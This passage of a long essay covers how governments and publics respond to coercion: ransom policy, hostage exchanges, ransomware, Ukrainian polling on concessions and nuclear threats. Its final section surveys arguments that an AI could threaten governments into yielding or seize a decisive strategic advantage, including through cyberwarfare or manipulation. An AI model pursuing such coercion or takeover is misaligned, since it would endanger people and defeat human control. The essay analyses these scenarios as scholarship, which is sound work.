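Secrecy makes all the results less reliable. Jenkins lists ten countries that reportedly paid, while Horner's article gives eight. In 2014 al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria released Peter Theo Curtis, an American journalist, after Qatar negotiated for him. His family and both governments denied that anyone had paid. Researchers have to record such a case as a concession or a refusal without knowing whether anyone paid, although the kidnappers know. START's *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012), an earlier review from a University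 of Maryland research centre, called the evidence on concessions and later attacks by violent extremist organisations inconclusive, despite its title.

Even if the estimates are right, they do not show whether refusing to pay saves hostages' lives. Jihadist groups executed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages, according to Loertscher and Milton. Suppose they would kidnap 100 Americans if the United States refused to pay, and kill 47. If paying led to 87 percent more kidnappings, they would kidnap 187, and fewer would die only if paying brought the execution rate below 25 percent. At the other Westerners' rate of 12 percent, about 22 would die.

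Nobody knows how much of the gap between 47 and 12 percent is due to policy. The United States was fighting these groups, and some of them wanted to kill Americans for propaganda. Almost three quarters of the executions took place within 30 days of capture, often too soon for a negotiation to have failed. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, which argues for paying, notes that the Islamic State reportedly asked for 100 million euros for the journalist James Foley, and doubts that money was its main motive. The calculation also leaves out the people a group might kill using the ransom money and the 87 additional people who would have been kidnapped.

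### What the United States changed in 2015

The murders of Foley and other Americans in 2014 led President Obama to order a review of hostage policy. Officials had warned at least two families that they could face prosecution if they paid a ransom, because American law forbids material support for terrorist organisations.

In 2015 the Obama administration issued Presidential Policy Directive 30 (PPD-30), the *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts*. It still bars the government from giving hostage-takers a ransom, a release of prisoners or a change of policy, but it lets officials talk to the captors, directly or through intermediaries, and help families do the same. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) explained that "no concessions" did not mean "no communication." The Justice Department indicated that it would not prosecute hostages' relatives.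 Jenkins writes that the department had never considered prosecuting them, so the announcement mainly confirmed existing practice. The government also created a team led by specialists from several agencies to recover hostages, and a presidential envoy to negotiate with other governments.

The directive does not apply when a foreign government confirms that it is holding an American, so a president can trade prisoners with Russia or Iran without breaking the rule. When an armed group captures a soldier in a war, the laws of war may guide the American response, which allows for the traditional exchange of prisoners. President Trump's first administration kept the directive and cited it in a memorandum on intelligence about captives.

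### How governments get round the rule

European governments that paid ransoms usually did so through intermediaries and described the money as something else, such as development aid. In July 2014 the New York Times estimated that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had earned at least 125 million dollars from kidnappings since 2008, mostly from European governments. In 2013 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies that included France, Germany and Italy, had promised to reject ransoms to terrorists. According to New America, France nevertheless paid the Islamic State in 2014.

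France had tried to be firmer before. After a failed attempt to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau in 2010, President Sarkozy said his government would pay less often and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages who died between 2001 and 2016, 12 died after that failed rescue. The numbers are small, and France also went to war against jihadists in Mali in 2013. But kidnappers who had learned to expect money from France had no reason to stop as soon as the president announced a new policy, so the hostages they already held were in greater danger.

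The United States made its own exchange in May 2014, sending five senior Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in return for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. The Taliban had captured him in 2009 after he walked away from his base in Afghanistan. Obama's officials could call this an exchange of prisoners of war because the United States had never listed the Afghan Taliban as a foreign terrorist organisation. It had, however, listed the Haqqani network, the Taliban faction holding Bergdahl. In a Pew Research Center poll the following month, 43 percent of Americans called the exchange wrong and 34 percent called it right, yet 56 percent said the country should do all it could to bring home a captured soldier whatever the circumstances. After the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, several of the freed men took senior posts in its government.

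Exchanges with Russia fell outside the rule. In December 2022, President Biden traded Viktor Bout, a Russian arms dealer, for Brittney Griner, an American basketball player whom a Russian court had jailed for carrying cannabis oil. Less than four months later, Russia arrested Evan Gershkovich, an American reporter, on a charge of spying. He came home on 1 August 2024 in an exchange that sent 16 adult prisoners to the West and eight to Russia.

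President Putin's main demand in that exchange was Vadim Krasikov, whom a Berlin court had convicted of murdering a Chechen exile on behalf of the Russian state. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let him go, although Helmut Schmidt had refused to free prisoners in exchange for Schleyer 47 years earlier. Germany got people out of Russian prisons, including critics of Putin, but it showed that Russia could recover an assassin if it held enough foreigners and dissidents. Russia arrested Gershkovich soon after releasing Griner, which suggests that the earlier exchange encouraged Russia to seek another, though it was also at war in Ukraine and arresting many people it considered hostile.

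Iran has also traded prisoners. In September 2023 it released five Americans, and the Biden administration freed five Iranians and let South Korea transfer six billion dollars of frozen Iranian oil money to accounts in Qatar. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American and Qatari officials agreed to keep Iran from using the money.

### Punishing states that take hostages

The second Trump administration kept making prisoner exchanges but tried to deter states from detaining Americans. An executive order of September 2025 allowed the secretary of state to name a country a "state sponsor of wrongful detention" and impose sanctions, export controls and travel limits. Congress put the power into law in December. According to Newsmax's *Rubio Slams Iran Over Detentions, Urges Americans to Leave* (2026), the law also requires the secretary to report on whether nine countries, including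 Russia and China, should be given that designation.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio named Iran the first state sponsor of wrongful detention on 27 February 2026 and added Afghanistan on 9 March. A lawyer for Reza Valizadeh, a journalist imprisoned in Iran, thought the label would help but did not expect it to free his client (Hansler, 2026, *Trump administration designates Iran as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, so nobody will know what the label alone would have achieved there.

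Afghanistan shows what the policy is meant to stop. The Taliban seized the academic Dennis Coyle six days after releasing another American, Ryan Corbett, in January 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump administration designates Afghanistan as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*. The group had freed Corbett in exchange for a Taliban prisoner serving a life sentence in the United States. The Taliban denied holding Americans for ransom and said it had detained people for breaking the law.

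Rubio also threatened to stop Americans using their passports to visit Iran, as the government already does for North Korea. Such a ban, like airport metal detectors, would make hostages harder to take, but it would also cut many Iranian-Americans off from their families. Meanwhile, the prisoner exchanges continued to reward captors. Trump's envoy, Adam Boehler, said in March 2026 that the administration had helped bring home 175 people, 100 of them Americans, since January 2025.

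### Israel and the price of hostages

In June 2006 fighters from Gaza crossed into Israel through a tunnel and captured a young soldier, Gilad Shalit. Hamas, which took control of Gaza the following year, held him for more than five years. Israel could not find him, and his parents camped outside the prime minister's residence. On 18 October 2011 Hamas released him in exchange for 1,027 prisoners, about 280 of whom were serving life sentences.

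A poll for the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth found that 79 percent of Israelis supported the exchange and 14 percent opposed it. About half also said they worried about its effect on security, so many Israelis supported it despite knowing the risk. Soon afterwards, a committee led by former chief justice Meir Shamgar recommended strict limits on future exchanges, but the government never adopted them.

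Yahya Sinwar, one of the prisoners freed in the Shalit exchange, became the leader of Hamas in Gaza in 2017 and planned the attack of 7 October 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. That day Saleh al-Arouri, a senior Hamas official, said the group now had enough captives to free every Palestinian in Israeli jails. The Shalit exchange had also shown Hamas how much Israel would give for one soldier. This is the most dramatic example of *F*, the cost of further demands, in the record. But Hamas might have made a similar attack under another leader, and the attackers had aims besides taking hostages.

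Israel went to war to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. Three agreements over the next two years brought most of the survivors home:

| Agreement | Hostages released | Palestinians released | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 (Shalit) | 1 soldier | 1,027 | None of comparable weight |
| November 2023 | 105, including 24 foreign workers | 240, all women and teenagers | A truce, which lasted seven days, and more aid |
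| January to March 2025 | 33, of whom 25 were alive, and 5 Thai workers | About 1,900 | A six-week truce and a partial withdrawal |
| October 2025 | 20 alive, and the bodies of 28 others | Almost 2,000, including 250 serving life or long sentences | A ceasefire and withdrawal from almost half of Gaza |

In November 2023 Israel released three prisoners, none convicted of murder, for each Israeli hostage. In early 2025 the terms were generally 30 prisoners for each civilian hostage and 50 for each female soldier. Hamas asked for the least in return for women and children, whom it also found hardest to justify holding, and much more for soldiers and men. It held 251 people but did not win 251 times what it had won for Shalit. Each agreement also included some relief from the war, which had become a more urgent demand than the release of prisoners.

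Many Israelis were ready to make a deal sooner than their government was. In an Israel Democracy Institute survey in May 2024, 56 percent of Jewish Israelis thought an agreement to free the hostages should take priority over an attack on the city of Rafah, and 37 percent thought the reverse. In early March 2025, the institute found that 73 percent of Israelis wanted to go on to the second stage of that year's agreement, in which Israel would end the war, withdraw and release more prisoners in exchange for the remaining hostages. Israel instead resumed heavy bombing on 18 March. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu depended on far-right ministers who had threatened to bring down his government if he ended the war.

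These polls cast some doubt on the usual fear that democratic voters will force a government to give in. Most Israelis favoured concessions for two years, and large crowds demonstrated for them every week, but the government still refused the main demand. However, the Israelis who wanted a deal were trying to save a small number of hostages rather than themselves.

Force alone did not free most of the hostages. Soldiers rescued eight people alive during the war in Gaza, while negotiations brought home more than 150. In December 2023 Israeli troops mistakenly killed three hostages who had escaped, and in August 2024 captors killed six others as soldiers approached. The fighting did weaken Hamas, and Israel killed its leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October 2024. By October 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead.

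The October 2025 agreement depended on assuring Hamas that Israel would not resume the war. Hamas gave up all its living hostages, its main protection against attack, while Israeli troops still held about half of Gaza. It had reason to distrust Israel, which had resumed bombing in March after receiving the first 33 hostages. This time the United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey backed the terms, and President Trump publicly declared the war over. The American government had also negotiated directly with Hamas that spring, which PPD-30 allowed because it permits communication with hostage-takers, even though the United States lists Hamas as a terrorist organisation. In May Hamas released an Israeli-American soldier, Edan Alexander.

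### Ransoms for hospitals and fuel

Criminals began to hold data hostage in the 2010s. They use ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files, and offer to sell the key needed to unlock them. Attackers now usually steal the data too, and threaten to publish it. They work from places such as Russia, where the police rarely arrest them. They attack thousands of organisations a year, so attackers and victims can both learn from experience.

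Ireland's health service refused to pay a ransom after a group called Conti encrypted its computers on 14 May 2021. Hospitals across the country cancelled appointments and went back to pen and paper. Conti reportedly wanted 20 million dollars, and the prime minister, Micheál Martin, said publicly that the government would pay nothing. Six days after the attack, Conti handed over the decryption key for free, while still threatening to publish patients' records. It never explained why, but it may have feared the attention that came with crippling a country's hospitals. Even with the key, the health service took until September to restore almost all its systems, by which time it had spent tens of millions of euros. A review by the consultants PwC concluded that recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key, so Ireland's refusal succeeded partly because the attackers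 relented.

Colonial Pipeline, an American company that carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast, paid a ransom. A group called DarkSide attacked its office computers on 7 May 2021, a week before the attack on Ireland. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Within a day, its chief executive, Joseph Blount, agreed to pay 75 bitcoin, then worth about 4.4 million dollars. The decryption key worked so slowly that the company relied largely on its own backups, and the pipeline restarted on 12 May. In June the Justice Department seized 63.7 of the bitcoin. The White House had treated the payment as a private company's decision, and the government kept its own rule on concessions even though the payment was meant to end a national fuel shortage.

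The attack on Change Healthcare shows that paying a ransom can achieve nothing. The company, part of UnitedHealth Group, handled about 15 billion medical transactions a year, including payments to hospitals and pharmacies. In February 2024 criminals using ransomware from a group called BlackCat shut down its systems. UnitedHealth paid 22 million dollars in bitcoin, partly to protect patients' data. BlackCat's leaders apparently kept the money and disappeared without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. The partner said he still had the data, and in April another group demanded a second ransom. The theft eventually affected about 190 million people, more than half the population of the United States. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the decision to pay was his and was one of the hardest he had ever made.

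A ransomware attack on a hospital can kill people, although this is hard to prove in any single case. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 had killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older people. They compared patients already in a hospital when an attack began with similar patients at other times and in other hospitals. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a laboratory company that tests blood for several London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. Because these deaths are spread over many hospitals and years, a government can tolerate them more easily than the deaths of hostages whose names the public knows.

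Victims have become less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers, reported that 85 percent of its cases ended in payment in early 2019 and only 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups explain much of the change, as do cases in which victims paid and their data leaked anyway. Coveware's figures cover only organisations that ask for its help. Attacks have continued in large numbers, partly because attackers need only a few large payments to make a profit.

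### Banning ransom payments

Some governments have made refusal a legal duty for public bodies. Since 2021, North Carolina has barred state agencies and local governments from paying attackers or even communicating with them, which is stricter than PPD-30. Florida followed with a ban on payment in 2022. In 2023, most of the roughly fifty members of a US-led alliance against ransomware declared that national government institutions should not pay. The declaration has no legal force and does not cover private companies such as Colonial Pipeline.

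In July 2025, the British government proposed a much broader ban, which would forbid payments by all public bodies, including the National Health Service, schools and local councils, and by operators of essential services such as energy and water. Nearly three quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban. Other companies would have to tell the government before they paid. Parliament still had to approve the ban, and the cyber security bill that ministers introduced that November did not include it. At the start of 2026, the bans in force covered only public bodies in a few places. Australia chose to leave payment legal, but since May 2025 larger businesses there have had to report any ransom payment within 72 hours.

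A ban on ransom payments, backed by penalties, follows Sandler and Arce's suggestion for making a government keep its pledge. Attackers who expect officials to obey the ban may choose targets elsewhere. But they may also doubt that a government would let patients die to keep its own law, and test this by attacking the most vital service they can reach. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of industry and government experts, advised against an immediate ban in 2024 because many organisations could not yet recover without paying, and because some would pay secretly and stop reporting attacks to the police. An exemption for emergencies would spare patients, but attackers would learn from it what kind of emergency to create.

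## 2022 to 2026: Ukraine and Iran under bombardment and nuclear threat

Pollsters in Ukraine have asked people about concessions throughout the war, whereas the Americans who studied morale in bombed Germany and Japan could interview most people only after those countries surrendered. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and demanded that Ukraine disarm, become neutral and remove leaders whom President Putin called Nazis. That September it claimed four regions in the south and east, in addition to Crimea, which it had seized in 2014.

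### Land for peace

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) first asked its main question about territorial concessions in May 2022. Interviewers call randomly generated mobile numbers, read out two statements in random order and ask which one the person agrees with more. As translated in KIIS's *Readiness of the Ukrainian Population for Territorial Concessions*, one statement is that Ukraine may surrender some land if this brings peace sooner and keeps the country independent. The other is that "under no circumstances should Ukraine give up any of its territories," even if that means a longer war and a threat to its independence.

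Since 2022, Gallup has asked Ukrainians whether their country should fight until it wins or negotiate an end to the war as soon as possible.

| | KIIS: give up no territory | KIIS: may give up some | Gallup: fight until victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 80% | 8–10% | 73% |
| 2023 (KIIS: May) | over 80% | 8–10% | 63% |
| 2024 (KIIS: October) | 58% | 32% | 38% |
| 2025 (KIIS: December) | 53% | 33% | 24% |

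According to Re: Russia (2024), Ukrainians' opposition to any concession hardly changed until the autumn of 2023, even though Russia had been attacking power stations since October 2022 and had caused a winter of blackouts. Opposition fell to 55 percent by May 2024, after Ukraine's summer offensive had failed. This fits Pape's view that losing hope of victory matters more than civilian suffering, though Congress was also holding up American military aid for much of that period.

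Ukrainians' support for concessions depended on what was being conceded. *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions* reports that KIIS asked about three options separately in late 2025. Only 18 percent would hand over land that Ukraine still held, and 25 percent would officially recognise some territory as Russian. But 39 percent would accept freezing the front line without any such recognition, while 50 percent would not. In October 2025, support for a freeze ranged from 26 percent in the west of the country to 46 percent in the east, where most of the fighting was (Euromaidan Press, *KIIS*, 2025).

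In 2026 KIIS also asked about the demand that Ukraine give Russia all of Donbas, its eastern industrial region, in return for security guarantees. In January, 52 percent rejected this outright, 31 percent would accept it as a difficult compromise and 9 percent would agree easily (Interfax-Ukraine, *Most Ukrainians against giving up territories for security guarantees*, 2026). By mid-October, 61 percent rejected it and 35 percent were open to it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Majority of Ukrainians oppose ceding Donbas for security guarantees*, 2026).

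KIIS does not interview people in occupied areas or people who have left the country. Some of the people it reaches may also hesitate to tell a stranger on the phone that they would give in.

### Tired of the war, opposed to Russia's terms

In April 2026, 66 percent of Ukrainians wanted a negotiated end to the war as soon as possible and 24 percent wanted to fight until victory, according to Gallup's *Ukrainians Sour on U.S. Leadership* (2026). In 2022 the figures were almost the reverse. Gallup called its 2025 result a collapse in support for the war effort. However, the question does not specify terms, so a person can choose negotiation while expecting Ukraine to reject Russia's demands.

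Most Ukrainians seem to hold that combination of views. In 2025, 69 percent told Gallup they wanted negotiations. KIIS also asked that year about Russia's plan. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the plan would have Ukraine shrink its army, renounce NATO, surrender cities it still held and recognise the occupied territories as Russian. At the end of the year, 74 percent called it completely unacceptable and 17 percent were ready to accept it, according to Do Rzeczy's *Ustępstwa terytorialne na rzecz Rosji*. But the Ukrainian news site Babel reports that in September 2026, 69 percent would agree to a frozen front without legal recognition if Ukraine also moved towards joining the European Union and NATO.

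In late November 2026, after talks between Ukraine, Russia and the United States in Abu Dhabi, 50 percent of Ukrainians polled by Rating Group said peace mattered more than any victory, and 40 percent said the reverse. According to h.ua's *72% українців хочуть референдум щодо можливих територіальних поступок* (2026), 72 percent wanted a referendum on any territorial concessions, and 17 percent wanted the president to decide. President Volodymyr Zelensky was offering a truce along the existing front line, which he called a very big compromise. His government had moved a long way from its earlier aim of recovering all of Ukraine's territory, but it had not granted Russia's main demands.

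Distrust explains part of the refusal. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for promises from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders. Anton Hrushetsky, who directs KIIS, thinks Ukrainians expect that surrender now would almost inevitably expose them to genocide later. If he is right, *q*, the chance of harm after compliance in the first section's inequality, would be nearly as high as *p*, and even a terrible threat would give them little reason to comply.

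### What Ukrainians would not trade

*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon, 2024) tested how much harm Ukrainians would accept to avoid particular concessions, which a poll question cannot show. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In July 2022, the researchers asked 1,160 Ukrainians to imagine that Zelensky was considering different strategies for the next three months, and to choose one strategy from each pair they were shown. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

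Dill, Howlett and the same colleague repeated the experiment between December 2024 and January 2025 and reported it in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026). Half of the 2,580 people they interviewed saw the original version, and the other half saw one that covered a full year, with much higher military deaths and nuclear risk.

| Feature | Original version, three months | Harsher version, one year |
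|---|---|---|
| Territory recognised as Russian | None; Crimea; Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | The same |
| Political outcome | Full autonomy; neutrality outside the EU and NATO; Russian-controlled government | The same |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000; 12,000; 24,000 | The same |
| Military deaths | 6,000; 12,000; 24,000 | 40,000; 80,000; 160,000 |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | 0; 5; 15% | 5; 10; 45% |

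Ukrainians surveyed in 2022 were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it ended with a Russian-controlled government rather than full autonomy. They were 20 points less likely to choose one that gave up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. When they could reject a Russian-controlled government, 79 percent did so, whatever the expected deaths or nuclear risk.

People did care about the deaths. If two strategies offered the same territory and the same political outcome, they tended to pick the one that would kill fewer people. But if the strategies also differed in territory or politics, the costs affected their choices by less than 6 points. They were also no more willing to accept heavy losses for a good outcome than for a bad one, though people weighing benefits against costs would have been.

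By the winter of 2024–25, giving up all three territories reduced support for a proposal by 12 points, down from 20. People also objected less to neutrality. They still rejected a Russian-controlled government almost as often, 76 percent of the time in the original version and 77 percent in the harsher one. Raising the highest nuclear risk from 15 to 45 percent increased its effect by only 4 points.

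*Ukrainians are not willing to give up territory or sovereignty* (The Conversation, 2022) calculated that a strategy would have to cause about 12 million more civilian deaths to put people off as much as a Russian-controlled government did. The highest number shown to participants was 24,000, so this extends the trend 500 times beyond the data. The estimate reflects how little deaths affected people's choices within the range tested, but it can't be used to predict whether Ukrainians would hold out if millions of deaths were likely. Participants were also given the probability of a nuclear strike, but not how many people it would kill.

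The strategies listed deaths only for the next three months or year, so people who expected Russian rulers to go on killing after that might still have been weighing the expected losses. The researchers accept that long-term danger partly explains the reaction, but they think the reaction was too strong for that to be the only reason.

At talks in Istanbul in March 2022, while Russian troops were outside Kyiv, Zelensky's negotiators had offered to make Ukraine permanently neutral in exchange for security guarantees. That would have meant giving up one of the things most people in the experiment wanted to keep. The talks failed that spring, and one of the disputes was over whether Russia could veto help for Ukraine after another attack.

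### Do people who suffer more concede more?

Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Red lines versus negotiables*, surveyed Ukrainians twice in July 2022 and again in May 2023. They described a peace agreement to each person and randomly inserted a demand that Ukraine would have to accept, such as Zelensky's resignation. Many would consider letting the separatist parts of Donbas vote on which country to belong to. They would not recognise Crimea as Russian or promise to stay out of the European Union.

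In 2022, Ukrainians who had been under gunfire, sheltered from bombs or seen injuries were in some cases more willing to compromise than others. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) also found that year that people displaced by the war were the most likely to support an immediate ceasefire. Ten months later, support for a settlement had fallen, especially among people who had lost friends or relatives.

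That looks like hardening, but Getmansky and colleagues note that optimism about the war also reduced support for a deal. Their last survey was just before the summer offensive, when many Ukrainians expected to win. Dill and colleagues found that people more affected by the war were less opposed to concessions in both 2022 and 2024–25, but they found no sign that opinion had changed more in places that were shelled more. They did not survey the same people each time, so some may have hardened while others softened.

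### Winters without light or heat

In the cold winter of 2025–26, Russian attacks left thousands of apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating. In the late-January KIIS survey, opinion on Donbas had not changed significantly since mid-January. But by April only 48 percent of Ukrainians were willing to endure the war for as long as necessary, a low point. The share had recovered to 61 percent by early August (Aris 2026, *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds*). Morale may have suffered during the winter, although many people were also undecided in April.

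That autumn KIIS asked a question much closer to an ultimatum, in which people were to suppose that Russia tried to leave them without light, heat and sewerage during the winter. In late October, after large power cuts had begun, 76 percent said Ukraine should continue armed resistance even in that case. Another 15 percent would meet any Russian demand, even if it looked like capitulation, and 9 percent didn't know. *Російські удари по Україні, українські удари по російських НПЗ та довіра Президенту* (Hrushetskyi, 2026), the institute's report on the survey, found almost no change since late summer.

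In Kyiv, which Russia had been hitting with ballistic missiles, 84 percent favoured continuing and 10 percent would meet any demand. In the east, 58 percent favoured continuing and 24 percent would meet any demand. KIIS interviewed only 828 people in total, so the regional differences are uncertain, but they suggest that people under attack far from the front may react differently from people whose towns Russian soldiers might soon capture.

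The United States, Ukraine's most powerful supporter, also pressed it to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, although Russia had promised nothing in return. In October, Washington reached a "diesel deal" with Russia, eased sanctions and reduced the intelligence it gave Ukraine. In the KIIS survey, 80 percent said Ukraine should continue the refinery attacks even if the United States cut off or limited its help.

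Support for fighting on was 60 percent among people interviewed just before the deal and 62 percent after this pressure, a difference well within the margin of error. The headline of Mukhina (2026), *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas*, describes this as a rise. The pressure did not soften opinion, but the figures do not show that it hardened opinion either.

### Russia's nuclear threats

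On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. In September 2022, after Ukraine had recaptured much of the Kharkiv region, he said he would use every available means to protect Russian territory and was not bluffing. He then declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Ukrainian troops entered Lyman, a town in one of them, the day after the annexation ceremony, and liberated the city of Kherson in November.

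In October 2022, President Biden said that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since 1962. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that American intelligence agencies thought there was a 50 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if its forces in Kherson faced a catastrophic defeat. The Biden administration privately warned Russia of severe consequences and kept supplying Ukraine. The leaders of China and India also publicly expressed disapproval. Using the weapon would probably have damaged Russia's own interests badly, which is consistent with Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation of why earlier nuclear threats failed.

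The threats had more effect on Ukraine's supporters. NATO governments refused to send troops or to shoot down Russian aircraft over Ukraine, and Biden said a direct clash with Russia would mean a third world war. The United States took months or years to agree to send tanks, fighter jets and longer-range missiles, and did not let Ukraine fire those missiles into Russia until November 2024. German Chancellor Scholz refused to send Taurus cruise missiles. In September 2022 Elon Musk declined to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet, because he feared Russia might respond with nuclear weapons.

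Governments had other reasons to hold back, including small stocks of missiles. Still, the pattern fits Schelling's distinction. Putin's threats helped deter NATO from joining the war, which required it only to stay out, but they did not compel Ukraine to abandon land it was fighting for. Ukraine's supporters became bolder as each new kind of weapon arrived without a nuclear response. On 19 November 2024, Russia published a doctrine that allowed nuclear use in more circumstances, and Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia the same day. Russia responded by firing a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro.

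UBN's *Even a nuclear strike would not deter 89% of Ukrainians* (2023) reports a poll, published that February, in which 89 percent of Ukrainians said they would want to keep fighting after a Russian nuclear attack. People can say this more easily about an imagined attack than after a real one. The poll also dates from the period when Ukrainians were most confident of winning.

People in the countries supporting Ukraine were frightened too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2022, 58 percent of Americans feared that their country was heading towards nuclear war with Russia, yet 73 percent wanted it to keep supporting Ukraine despite Russia's nuclear warnings. Europeans were more divided. In a ten-country survey that the European Council on Foreign Relations published in June 2022, 35 percent wanted peace as soon as possible, even if Ukraine had to give up land, and 22 percent thought that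 only a clear Russian defeat could bring peace.

### Iran refuses to surrender

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump demanded "unconditional surrender." Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, refused on television. The fighting ended in a ceasefire without an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors.

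The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei on the first day. Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing was finished. Less than two weeks later, clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him, and no uprising followed in the first weeks of the war. The authorities had killed thousands of protesters in January, so Iranians knew they might be killed if they revolted. As in Germany in 1944, many people disliked their rulers but lacked the means to remove them.

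Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. It also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised world oil prices. In March, Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power stations unless it reopened the strait, then postponed his deadline several times. On 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not agree to a deal. Shortly before the deadline, Pakistan arranged a two-week ceasefire. Iran agreed to let ships pass in coordination with its armed forces, and the United States suspended its bombing and agreed to discuss Iran's proposals.

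Iran made a concession within hours of an explicit threat of mass harm. But it had already suffered more than five weeks of attacks, and it got a halt to the bombing in return and kept its claim to control the strait. A few days later, American negotiators in Islamabad wanted Iran to give up enriching uranium, and the talks ended without a deal. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports, but in November Iran had still not surrendered.

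Nobody can measure Iranian opinion reliably. People surveyed by telephone may suspect that the state is listening. GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, recruits people online, partly through software that evades censorship, but they may be more hostile to the government than other Iranians. After the war of June 2025, it reported that 44 percent blamed Iran's government for starting the war and 33 percent blamed Israel. This doesn't tell us how many Iranians would have accepted Trump's terms. In 2026 the authorities cut most people off from the internet, which made online surveys harder too. In any case, Iran's decisions depended on a few leaders, without a public vote.

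### Israelis and people in the Gulf

An Israel Democracy Institute survey in June 2025, taken while Iranian missiles were landing in Israeli cities, found that about 70 percent of Israelis supported their government's attack on Iran. Support was above 80 percent among Jewish Israelis, while most Arab citizens opposed the attack. Surveys in the first days of the 2026 war again found overwhelming support among Jewish Israelis. Israelis had shelters, sirens and missile defences, and their government had started both campaigns. Iran had not offered to spare them in return for a concession, so the surveys measure willingness to bear attacks rather than to refuse a demand.

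There seem to be no comparable published surveys of people in the Gulf monarchies under Iranian fire. Most residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners who cannot vote there, and many could go home. The rulers had to worry about losing workers and investors as well as lives.

### Flight, weapons and allies

By 2024 the war had driven 15.8 million Ukrainians from their homes, about 6.5 million of them to other countries, according to figures cited by Getmansky and colleagues. Flight reduces the harm a threat can do. It also changes who is left to endure the bombing and answer pollsters. Most men of military age could not legally leave Ukraine, but their families could, so a man could favour resistance without expecting his children to die for it. When Israel bombed Tehran in 2025, many residents drove to the countryside. People in Gaza had almost nowhere to go, but Hamas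 still fought for two years, because the civilians who suffered most could not make its decisions.

Ukraine had weapons, so it could hope to get better terms by refusing to give in. Its allies supplied much of what it needed, but by 2026 it was also making its own long-range drones and could hit Russian refineries without American permission. The Lebanese group Hezbollah and allied Iraqi militias fought on Iran's side, but no powerful state did. Iran could still put pressure on American voters by raising the price of petrol. The Czechoslovak and Danish leaders who yielded to Germany within hours had no similar way to apply pressure.

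## 2014 to 2026: The argument that an AI could force governments to yield

In 2014 the best-known account of a hostile AI had it conquering the world outright. By 2023 at least one researcher had described an AI that would first scare governments into leaving it alone. That strategy is much closer to what bombers and hostage-takers have tried.

### From conquest to threats

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI that could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. Such an AI would have good reason to behave well until it had that advantage and then strike. It would not need to bargain, because nobody could stop it.

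Domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could threaten destruction but did not dominate other countries. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then using threats to secure American supremacy. The government never tried this, and its nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

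Readers of Bostrom's book speculated about this case in an online group run by the researcher Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One thought that a few atomic bombs, quickly replaced, might have been enough to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A third doubted that the American government would have accepted a 50-50 gamble between supremacy and its own destruction, but thought an AI less averse to risk might.

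Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, argued that an AI needs only a "major strategic advantage" to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he took to mean a risk of ten million or more deaths. An AI could gain this advantage without surpassing humans at everything, if it was good enough at cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people.

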